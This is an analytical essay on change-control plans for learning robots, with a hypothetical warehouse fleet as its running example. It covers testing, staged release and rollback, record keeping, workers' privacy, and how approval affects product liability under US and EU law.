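Before releasing a new shared model, the manufacturer would compare it with both the original model and the best version approved so far. The new model's on-time delivery rate could be no more than one percentage point below that of the best version. The plan should be stricter about recognising people. In the slowest 5% of encounters, the new model could take at most 0.05 seconds longer than the original, a delay that adds about 8 centimetres of travel at top speed.

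Ordinary deliveries include too few dangerous moments, so the manufacturer would stage them in a test hall. It might begin with ten scenarios, such as a dummy arm reaching from behind a rack, a person crouching to pick something up, or a worker in a dark raincoat. If the robot completes 300 trials of one scenario without a failure, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below 1%. That is far from showing that the robot is safe, so the fixed limits have to address the remaining risk.

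The robots would also repeat each scenario at every approach speed they could have learned. If they choose speeds in steps of 0.1 metres per second, the only possible speeds are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Ten scenarios at four speeds, with 300 attempts at each, makes 12,000 runs. At a minute per run, ten robots could finish in 20 hours.

To test ordinary performance, the manufacturer could keep the data from a tenth of its sites out of training each month. A separate team would hold this data and tell the developers only whether the model had passed, so that they could not tune the next version to the test. The team would also have to record every attempt, because repeated tries make a lucky pass more likely.

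The list of test scenarios should grow. If a robot lost its approval because of a confirmed failure, Eide and Holt would require it to pass a test of that failure before getting the approval back. The warehouse manufacturer could go further and test every later model on every confirmed injury and serious near miss. After the broken wrist, each new model would have to pass a test with an arm reaching at shelf height, even if the engineers who remembered the accident had left.

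### Releasing a model and taking it back

Once a model passed, the manufacturer would release it to ten robots for a week, then to 100 for another week, and then to all 400. The manufacturer would do better to choose whole sites than individual robots, because workers rely on nearby robots behaving alike. The first sites would bear more of the risk, so they should agree to it and have someone on hand to stop the robots.

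Workers also need to know when a robot is about to change. UNECE requires carmakers to be able to tell a vehicle's user, before installing an update, what it is for and how it will change the vehicle's functions. They must also be able to tell the user afterwards whether the update succeeded. In a warehouse, the user who accepts the update may be a manager in an office, so the plan should also require a notice where people enter the aisles.

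The plan would specify in advance what should stop a release or restrict a robot.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Contact with a person, excessive force, or leaving the permitted area | The robot stops at once |
| An injury that needs treatment | All robots with that model slow to 0.3 metres per second while engineers investigate |
| 20 near misses during the 100-robot week | The release stops and those robots return to the earlier model |
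| Two readings outside the approved range of behaviour | The robot stops learning until someone checks it |
| A large change in the workplace, such as twice as many people | The manufacturer checks whether its tests still apply |

The threshold of 20 is based on a normal rate of one near miss per 1,000 hours, at which a hundred robots would have about 11 in a week. If near misses happen independently, robots running a harmless model would reach 20 about 1% of the time, while robots running a model that doubled the rate would reach it about 70% of the time. A lower threshold would stop more harmful models, but also more harmless ones. Very few near misses would occur in the ten-robot week, so that stage can reveal only severe problems.

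Eide and Holt propose a stricter rule, under which any near miss automatically suspends the robot's authorisation. At one near miss per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have about 190 suspensions a month. Warehouses would also have a strong reason to stop reporting near misses if each one took a robot out of service. Their sequel is more careful about single events, and would require an unusual reading to be confirmed before it could permanently restrict a robot. Otherwise, a faulty sensor could gradually remove all the robot's permissions.

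The row about the workplace comes from the same sequel. If a warehouse hires many temporary workers in December, its robots may have more near misses even though the robots haven't changed. Eide and Holt would reassess the robots for the new conditions rather than treat them as degraded. But a warehouse cannot wait weeks for a reassessment during its busiest season, so the plan should include a slower setting for such periods.

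Taking away a robot's permission to work is also different from cutting its power, because a hospital robot that switched off halfway through lifting a patient could cause the injury the rule was meant to prevent. Eide and Holt would have the robot slow down, finish any movement needed to leave people safe, and ask a qualified person to take over. A warehouse robot could put down its load and park away from crossings and fire exits. After a collision or a breach of the force limit, it might have to stop immediately, but it would need a way to release anyone it had trapped.

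Vehicle rules cover only part of what a robot would need for a rollback (a return to an earlier version). UNECE requires a vehicle to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or is interrupted. This requirement deals with failed installations, but the month-14 model installed correctly and then behaved badly. Bad behavior is harder to detect than a failed installation and may appear weeks later.

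Each robot should therefore keep its previous model and that model's local settings. Restoring the month-13 model while keeping a speed learned with the month-14 model would create another untested combination. Restoring the old model can also reintroduce a fault that the update fixed. In that case the plan would need a third option, in which the robot runs at 0.3 metres per second everywhere until the manufacturer has a safe replacement.

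A stopped robot also needs a way back into service. Eide and Holt suggest that it first propose actions for a person to confirm, then work under full supervision, and return to normal operation only after an audit of the cause. They worry that operators will try to avoid detection if suspension is permanent in practice. A site manager with 20 idle robots and a lorry waiting would have the same incentive.

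### Keeping 400 robots from becoming 400 versions

The tests on the shared model provide little evidence about how a robot will behave after local learning has changed it. There are three main ways to control this learning.

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze local changes until someone checks them | No untested change reaches the aisle | Checking 400 robots takes time |
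| Let robots learn within tight limits | The manufacturer can test every permitted setting in advance | Works only for a few simple settings |
| Reset robots periodically | Bad habits cannot build up for years | Useful learning disappears, and workers face a sudden change |

Tight limits are the best choice for the approach speed. Because the robots choose from four speeds, the manufacturer has only four settings to test with each new model, however many robots it sells. Even if a robot learns a different speed for each aisle, it uses only one of the four in any encounter.

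A robot that retrains part of a neural network on site needs a different method. It should save its proposed change and keep using the old version. It could send the change to the manufacturer, which would test it on the recorded encounters and a simulation of the staged ones. If an engineer needed an hour a month to review each robot's change, the fleet of 400 robots would occupy two or three engineers full time. The manufacturer may be able to afford that, but it could not afford the same review for 40,000 robots. It would then have to automate most of the review or give up this kind of local learning.

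Resets are most useful as a backup. If the manufacturer had not tested a new shared model with all the learned settings, it could return every robot to its slowest speed when it installed the model. The robots would then relearn their speeds. This is also easier on workers than an unexpected increase in speed.

Eide and Holt would deal with differences between robots by requiring each one to qualify for its own authorisation. In their example for an institution such as a hospital, they propose that a robot complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. One intervention in 400 hours would meet that target, but it is weak evidence, since the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the target. Supervising each of the 400 warehouse robots one-to-one for 400 hours would take about 90 people a full year. For a warehouse,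 testing the permitted settings would probably give better evidence for less money.

### Records for reconstructing an accident

After an accident, an investigator should be able to load the robot's exact software and settings into a test machine, play back what its sensors recorded, and see it make the same movement.

| Record | Contents | Proposed retention |
|---|---|---|
| Shared software | A working copy of every released model and limiter | Ten years after the last robot using it goes on sale |
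| Local learning | Learned speeds, stored notes and any retrained parts, saved daily and before each change | Ten years |
| Training history | Sites, dates and selection rules for the data, and the source of each correction or reward | Ten years for the list, three for the recordings |
| Sensor recordings | Camera, scanner, load and braking data | 72 hours normally; ten years after an injury |
| Movement and contact | Position, speed and force, without images | One year |

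The ten-year periods are proposals, based on the usual time limit for claims under the EU's new liability directive. They are longer than the EU's machinery rules require. Similarly, UNECE already requires carmakers to keep the documents behind an approval available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

Most of these records are small. One entry per robot per day for ten years makes about 1.5 million entries, which would fit on a phone. Sensor data takes far more space. If each robot produced 5 megabytes a second, the fleet would generate about 115 terabytes a day, and keeping all of it would be impractical and intrusive.

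The robot could instead record continuously over its oldest data, and save the minute before and the half minute after anything unusual. Hard braking, contact, a sudden rise in motor current or a worker pressing a report button could each trigger a save. The button is important because a robot that fails to detect a person may also fail to detect the incident. With six near misses a day, the saved clips would take up about 3 gigabytes.

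The robot left the aisle before the rack fell, so a video clip would not explain the fall. The movement and contact record might explain it, if it showed the same robot pressing against the same upright every afternoon for months. This record contains no images, so the manufacturer can justify keeping it longer than the clips.

The records also have to be trustworthy, especially when the company holding them may be a defendant. Eide and Holt recommend tying timestamps to an outside clock and including in each log entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an old entry would break the chain. The chain reveals tampering only if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint, so the robots could send one to the warehouse and the insurer every day. It cannot reveal an event the robot never logged.

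### Workers' privacy

The same records could become a detailed account of how people work. A robot's cameras pass the same workers hundreds of times a day. An investigator needs to know who taught the robot to hurry, and its log of corrections and rewards may show this, but the log may also show which supervisor was tired, slow or absent.

EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that keeping ordinary surveillance footage for more than 72 hours needs stronger justification, so the plan uses that period. Asking workers for consent does not solve the problem, because few feel free to refuse their employer. In Germany, a works council, which represents the employees, also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour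 or performance.

Blurring faces would damage the evidence, because the model may respond differently to a blurred image, and the replay would then no longer show what the robot did. The manufacturer could instead encrypt the original clip and use a blurred copy for routine work. Opening the original might require two keys, one held by the warehouse and the other by the workers' representatives, with a court able to order access if they disagreed.

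The training log could identify people by code in the same way. The plan should also forbid managers from using any of these records to discipline staff or measure their output. Without that rule, workers would have good reason to avoid the report button, and the manufacturer would lose some of its best information about near misses.

A worker who appears in a training recording may still ask the manufacturer to delete it, while a colleague injured by the robot may need it as evidence. EU law allows a company to refuse deletion if it needs the data for a legal claim, but the company may not yet know that there will be a claim when the request arrives. Keeping the list of training data for ten years and the recordings for three is an attempt to balance the two interests, though it would leave a person injured in the fourth year with less evidence.

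### Who approves the plan and each release

The manufacturer should name a safety engineer who signs each tested release, can refuse to sign, and does not report to the people responsible for sales. An outside assessor would approve the original plan and any change in the third class. EU law lets manufacturers assess many machines themselves, so for some of them hiring an assessor would be voluntary.

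Eide and Holt also want a named person at each site to be responsible for authorising the robots there. That person can reasonably confirm that the map is correct, that workers have heard about the update and that someone is available to stop the robots. The named person can't judge a neural network, so the plan should not require a signature that implies they have.

An assessor who approves a plan once may never learn how the manufacturer uses it. UN Regulation 156 partly addresses this problem for cars by limiting the certificate for a carmaker's update system to three years and letting authorities check samples of the carmaker's decisions. A robot's change-control plan could also expire after three years. Until then, the assessor could pick two releases a year without warning, repeat some of the staged tests, and review the failed attempts.

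Probably too few assessors have the skills for this. Even in medicine, which has the most experience, Carvalho (2025) counted only 15 AI devices with an authorised change plan by the end of 2024. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that researchers still need to develop principled rules for updating safety evidence as a system changes. Assessors therefore have no established rule for how much last year's tests count for this year's model.

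The plan can reduce the skills assessors need by relying on the limiter wherever possible. Engineers who certify machines already know how to check brakes, scanners and speed limits. A statistician could examine the monthly test without expertise in robots. The hardest job would be judging a retrained model that recognises people, and until more assessors can do that, it makes sense to approve such changes rarely.

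Cost is a more serious problem for small manufacturers. A company with 20 robots would have to run the same 12,000 staged tests as one with 400, so its testing cost per robot would be 20 times as high. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. This helps when a manufacturer replaces a wheel, but after retraining it is difficult to show that any part of the model's behaviour is unaffected.

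Small companies could share a test hall and a library of scenarios, perhaps through a trade association. Larger companies would benefit too, because the library would include near misses they had not seen. A small manufacturer could also retrain its model twice a year instead of monthly, which would cut the number of tests by five-sixths. Or it could sell a robot with a locked model and a fixed speed limit, and leave out local learning until it had enough customers to pay for the checks.

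## Does following an approved plan protect the manufacturer from paying?

A robot can hurt someone even if its manufacturer followed every step of a change-control plan approved by a regulator. In the United States, federal approval can stop the injured person from suing, but only over some medical devices. For other robots in the United States, and for all robots in the EU, following the plan is useful evidence but does not settle the claim.

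### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law in the United States overrides conflicting state law, an effect lawyers call preemption. Most injury claims rest on state law. In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on how closely the FDA examined the device.

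In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred claims against the design and label of a balloon catheter that had FDA premarket approval. The catheter had burst in a patient's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. Premarket approval required the FDA's most demanding review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. Medtronic then had to make the catheter almost exactly as its application described and get permission for any change that would affect safety. The court reasoned that a verdict against the design or label would impose a state requirement beyond the federal ones. Judges still apply this rule. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most claims over a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling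 Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025).

The court had reached a different result in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and her doctor blamed the lead that carried its signal to her heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through its 510(k) process after finding it substantially equivalent to older devices. Those reviews averaged 20 hours, and the FDA had told Medtronic that clearance was not official approval. The court let Lohr's design claim proceed because the FDA had compared the lead with older products and never required a particular design.

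Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k), so *Lohr* is usually the starting point. But some judges also block claims over devices subject to special controls, which are rules the FDA writes for a type of moderate-risk device. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (2024), a woman with diabetes said her glucose monitor had failed to warn her before her blood sugar dropped and she crashed her car. The monitor had reached the market through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. Judge James Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana held that the monitor's special controls were federal requirements and dismissed her design claim. Tauber (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend device companies, welcomed the decision and a similar one from Utah about a 510(k)-cleared device.

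### What a change-control plan adds

No court appears to have decided how preemption applies to a change made under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA's version of a plan approved in advance. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the model in a robot that helps patients walk, and a patient falls because the new version gives too little support.

If the robot had premarket approval and the manufacturer followed its plan, the manufacturer would argue that the FDA had approved the change in advance. Courts already protect manufacturers from claims over changes that the FDA reviews one at a time. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart leads, which the FDA had approved as a change to an earlier product. Bexis (2019), another defence lawyer, argues that juries may not second-guess how thoroughly the FDA reviewed a device,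 including one that learns.

But in *Riegel*, the FDA had examined the catheter itself, whereas under a PCCP it examines only the method for making and testing a new model. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, thinks this lighter review should leave "ample room" for product liability claims. Sundholm (2025), in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, reaches a similar conclusion about his proposal for a broader scheme, in which the FDA would approve the processes that developers and hospitals plan to follow. He also doubts that anyone can write a reliable change plan for a system too complex for people to understand.

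The answer may depend on what the patient criticises. If the FDA agreed that a new version could be up to two percentage points worse at detecting a stumble, a patient who says the limit should have been one point is asking a jury to replace a federal requirement. *Riegel* probably bars that claim. If the robot failed on wet floors, which none of the planned tests covered, a jury that sided with the patient would not contradict any FDA decision. Sharkey would have courts draw roughly this line, letting a claim proceed if it raises evidence of a risk that the FDA has not considered. A stricter court might bar both claims, since *Riegel* did not depend on whether the FDA had considered the particular way the catheter failed.

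If the robot had 510(k) clearance, the patient would rely on *Lohr*. The manufacturer could reply that its plan contains requirements for this specific robot, much like the special controls in *Dickson*. That reply is fairly strong if the FDA imposed a performance standard as a condition of the plan. It is weaker if the manufacturer proposed the test itself and the FDA mainly checked that the robot would remain equivalent to an older one.

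A manufacturer that departs from its plan loses most of its protection. In *Riegel*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that states may award damages for breaches of federal rules, because such claims add nothing to federal requirements. Before they have seen a company's files, patients often struggle to identify which rule it broke. A plan could help them because it lists specific steps, such as comparing each new model with the original. The patient would still have to show that skipping a step led to the injury and that state law imposed a matching duty.

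Alexander (2026) asks whether the software in use at the time of an injury was the same software the FDA approved. A device that learns could move beyond its approved limits without anyone deciding to change it, and a lawyer told Bloomberg Law in 2019 that preemption in such cases was a "gray area". Bexis disagrees, comparing this situation to a doctor using an approved device for an unapproved purpose, where the manufacturer keeps its protection. But a robot that has retrained itself beyond its limits is no longer the device the FDA approved, while the doctor's device is unchanged.

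### Leaving a known fault unrepaired

Suppose complaints revealed the lack of support in March, the plan allowed a correction, and the manufacturer still had not made it when the patient fell in September. The patient's claim would have some basis in drug law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue partly because the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA approval.

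Dickson tried a similar argument about her glucose monitor. Judge Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana let her amend her claim to show that Dexcom could have changed the label on its own, a decision that troubled Tauber (2024). The claim failed because the rule allowing such changes did not cover devices authorized through the De Novo route. The court also found no new evidence of danger, because accident reports were not enough without analysis linking them to the device. A robot's approved plan could give its manufacturer the permission that Dexcom lacked, and the robot's logs could provide better evidence of danger.

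If the robot has premarket approval, however, the patient would face another obstacle, because a PCCP allows the manufacturer to make changes but does not require it to. The appeals court in the Sprint Fidelis case reasoned that a state cannot require a warning that federal law merely permits, and the same reasoning would apply to an update. The manufacturer could then have permission to fix a known danger quickly, leave it unfixed, and owe the patient nothing for that choice. Federal law does require manufacturers to report injuries to the FDA, so patients might do better to argue that the manufacturer failed to report earlier ones, although courts disagree about whether patients can sue over that.

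| Patient's claim | Robot with premarket approval | Robot with 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| A change made under the plan was unsafe | Probably barred if it challenges a test the FDA approved; otherwise uncertain | Usually allowed |
| The manufacturer departed from the plan | Allowed if state law has a matching duty | Allowed |
| The manufacturer should have used the plan to fix a known fault | Probably barred | Federal law usually allows it, but few states require updates |

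### American robots without federal approval

No federal agency approves warehouse robots before sale, so their manufacturers have no approval to rely on. Courts would instead look to rules like section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which lets a jury treat compliance with a safety law as evidence that a product was safe but still find it defective. Safety laws are often minimum standards, and lawmakers may have written them before anyone knew about the danger. A product that breaks a safety law, however, is defective with respect to the risk the law was meant to reduce.

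Some states give manufacturers more protection. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if it followed a mandatory federal standard covering the risk that caused the harm. The injured person can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate.

Section 4 applies to laws and regulations, so it would not cover a voluntary industry standard or a plan that the manufacturer wrote for itself. The warehouse robot would not automatically be defective because the manufacturer skipped one of its own tests. If it were, manufacturers could reduce their risk of liability by promising fewer tests. But the injured worker's lawyer would ask why the manufacturer skipped a test that its own engineers considered necessary.

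### Compliance and breach in the EU

EU law has no equivalent of the protection in *Riegel*. Under Articles 3 and 15 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a member state cannot limit what manufacturers owe injured people under the directive. France, for example, could not exempt manufacturers from this liability if they followed an approved plan.

Article 11(1)(d) gives a manufacturer a narrow defence if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This would apply if, for example, a law required robots to sound an alarm so loud that it damaged people's hearing. It would not help the manufacturer in the warehouse case, because no law required its robots to approach people quickly. Approval of the plan would not change this, since the manufacturer proposed the plan and could have chosen a lower speed. Following a voluntary standard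 is not enough either, although a court can take it into account when deciding how safe the robot should have been.

Breaking a mandatory rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the worker suffered has a stronger effect, because it triggers the presumption of defect in Article 10(2)(b). Unlike section 4 of the American Restatement, the directive lets the manufacturer rebut this presumption, perhaps by showing that the robot was safe despite the violation.

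Departing from a voluntary plan would not by itself trigger the presumption, because the plan is not a mandatory requirement, but it could do so indirectly by breaching a rule that is mandatory. If the manufacturer let a robot exceed the planned speed limit, the robot might violate the EU's machinery rules on what machines may learn. A surgical robot that learned something outside its plan might need a new conformity assessment under the AI Act once those rules apply. A patient could argue that a missing assessment is enough for the presumption, because assessments exist to prevent injuries. The manufacturer would respond that the missing assessment is a procedural failure. The patient's case would be much stronger if the robot had also failed a technical safety requirement.

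### Planned changes and the ten-year limit

The plan can also affect how long the manufacturer remains liable, because only a substantial modification restarts the directive's ten-year limit. If a change counts as planned under safety law, and therefore not substantial, it will normally not be substantial under liability law either (Article 4(18)).

Suppose the manufacturer sells a warehouse robot in January 2027 and sends it planned updates for more than ten years. In March 2037 a worker is hurt because of an update released in February. The ten-year time limit expired in January, before the injury, so the worker cannot claim for a defective robot. If the February update had been an unplanned change that met the other conditions for a substantial modification, the worker might have had until 2047 to claim.

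The worker could still argue, as with robots sold before December 2026, that the new model is itself a new product. They could also bring a claim under national negligence law, which Article 2(4) preserves and which has its own time limits.

Two further points are uncertain. A surgical robot falls under both the AI Act and medical device law, and the directive does not specify what happens if a change is substantial under only one of them. An injured patient would argue that one is enough. Also, under Article 17, the new period starts when the modified product is "made available on the market or put into service". That wording fits a rebuilt machine that someone resells better than a robot that changes while in its owner's warehouse, though the directive's recitals support restarting the period in both cases.

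### How the plan's records can be used in court

Hogan Lovells' *Litigation readiness strategies for evolving AI product liability rules* lists version control, audit logs and preserved evidence among the main concerns for companies whose medical AI keeps learning. The warehouse manufacturer could use good records to show that the month-14 model passed every test, that its near-miss rate was normal during the trial release, and that the previous model would also have hit the worker. Without those records, the manufacturer would have to rely on its engineers' memories to support these claims in court.

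The worker could use the same records to prove their case. Suppose the plan required the manufacturer to stop a release after 20 near misses in a week, and the log records 24 and a manager's decision to continue. The worker could prove that the manufacturer knew about the danger and had already decided what a careful company should do. In the United States, this evidence might also support punitive damages. In the EU, the manufacturer would find it very hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

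A plan can help the worker's case even if the manufacturer followed it. If the plan's risk assessment mentioned the danger of combining an old learned speed with a new model, the manufacturer could not call the accident unforeseeable. Writing less down, as some lawyers may therefore advise, would be risky because the worker could argue that a company selling a learning robot should have assessed such an obvious danger, and the manufacturer would have no evidence that it had.

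Corrections after an accident raise a similar problem. Federal courts in the United States generally do not let an injured person use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, partly to avoid discouraging improvements. Under Article 7(2)(g) of the European Union's directive, courts must consider recalls and other safety interventions, including those by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer slowed all 400 robots after the broken wrist, an EU court could take that into account. Judges should be careful not to treat the slowdown as an admission, since a good plan would require it before anyone knew the cause.

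### Whether approval should limit liability

In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that regulators are better than juries at weighing a device's risks against its benefits, because a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. The FDA had, for example, allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternatives were poor. For learning devices, Covington's *AI Update Medical Software and Preemption* (2018) adds that suing developers who have met the FDA's requirements for their working practices could disrupt federal regulation. A manufacturer that fears a lawsuit over every update might also stop making useful ones.

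Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that even thorough reviews miss dangers, and that the 1976 law gave injured patients no federal compensation to replace their state claims. Both justices discussed the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and led to thousands of lawsuits. Scalia noted that many people saw it as proof that lawsuits could not control dangerous devices, but Ginsburg pointed out that Congress knew about the lawsuits when it passed the law and gave no sign of wanting to end them.

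Sharkey argues that lawsuits also reveal risks regulators did not know about, which is especially important for products that change after approval. Wagner's argument that manufacturers should bear the cost of accidents is another reason not to protect them. Insurance weakens manufacturers' incentive to be careful, but an insurer can charge more for a robot without a speed cap.

There is little direct evidence on how protection from liability affects safety. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied an American law that ended most of the manufacturer's liability for a small aircraft once it was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This is a weak argument for protecting robot manufacturers, because a robot's manufacturer can change its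 model every month, while the manufacturer of an old aircraft has already finished designing it. Warehouse workers also have little control over the model, whereas pilots can control how they fly.

The case for protection is strongest where a public regulator has examined the specific risk and decided that the benefits justify it. It is much weaker where an assessor chosen and paid by the manufacturer has approved only a general method. If lawmakers protected manufacturers anyway, they would need another way to compensate injured people. The United States has done this for childhood vaccines since the 1980s through a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A similar charge on robots could fund payments to injured workers without a long dispute about defects. The charge should be higher for manufacturers whose robots injure more people, so that careful companies don't pay for accidents caused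 by careless ones.
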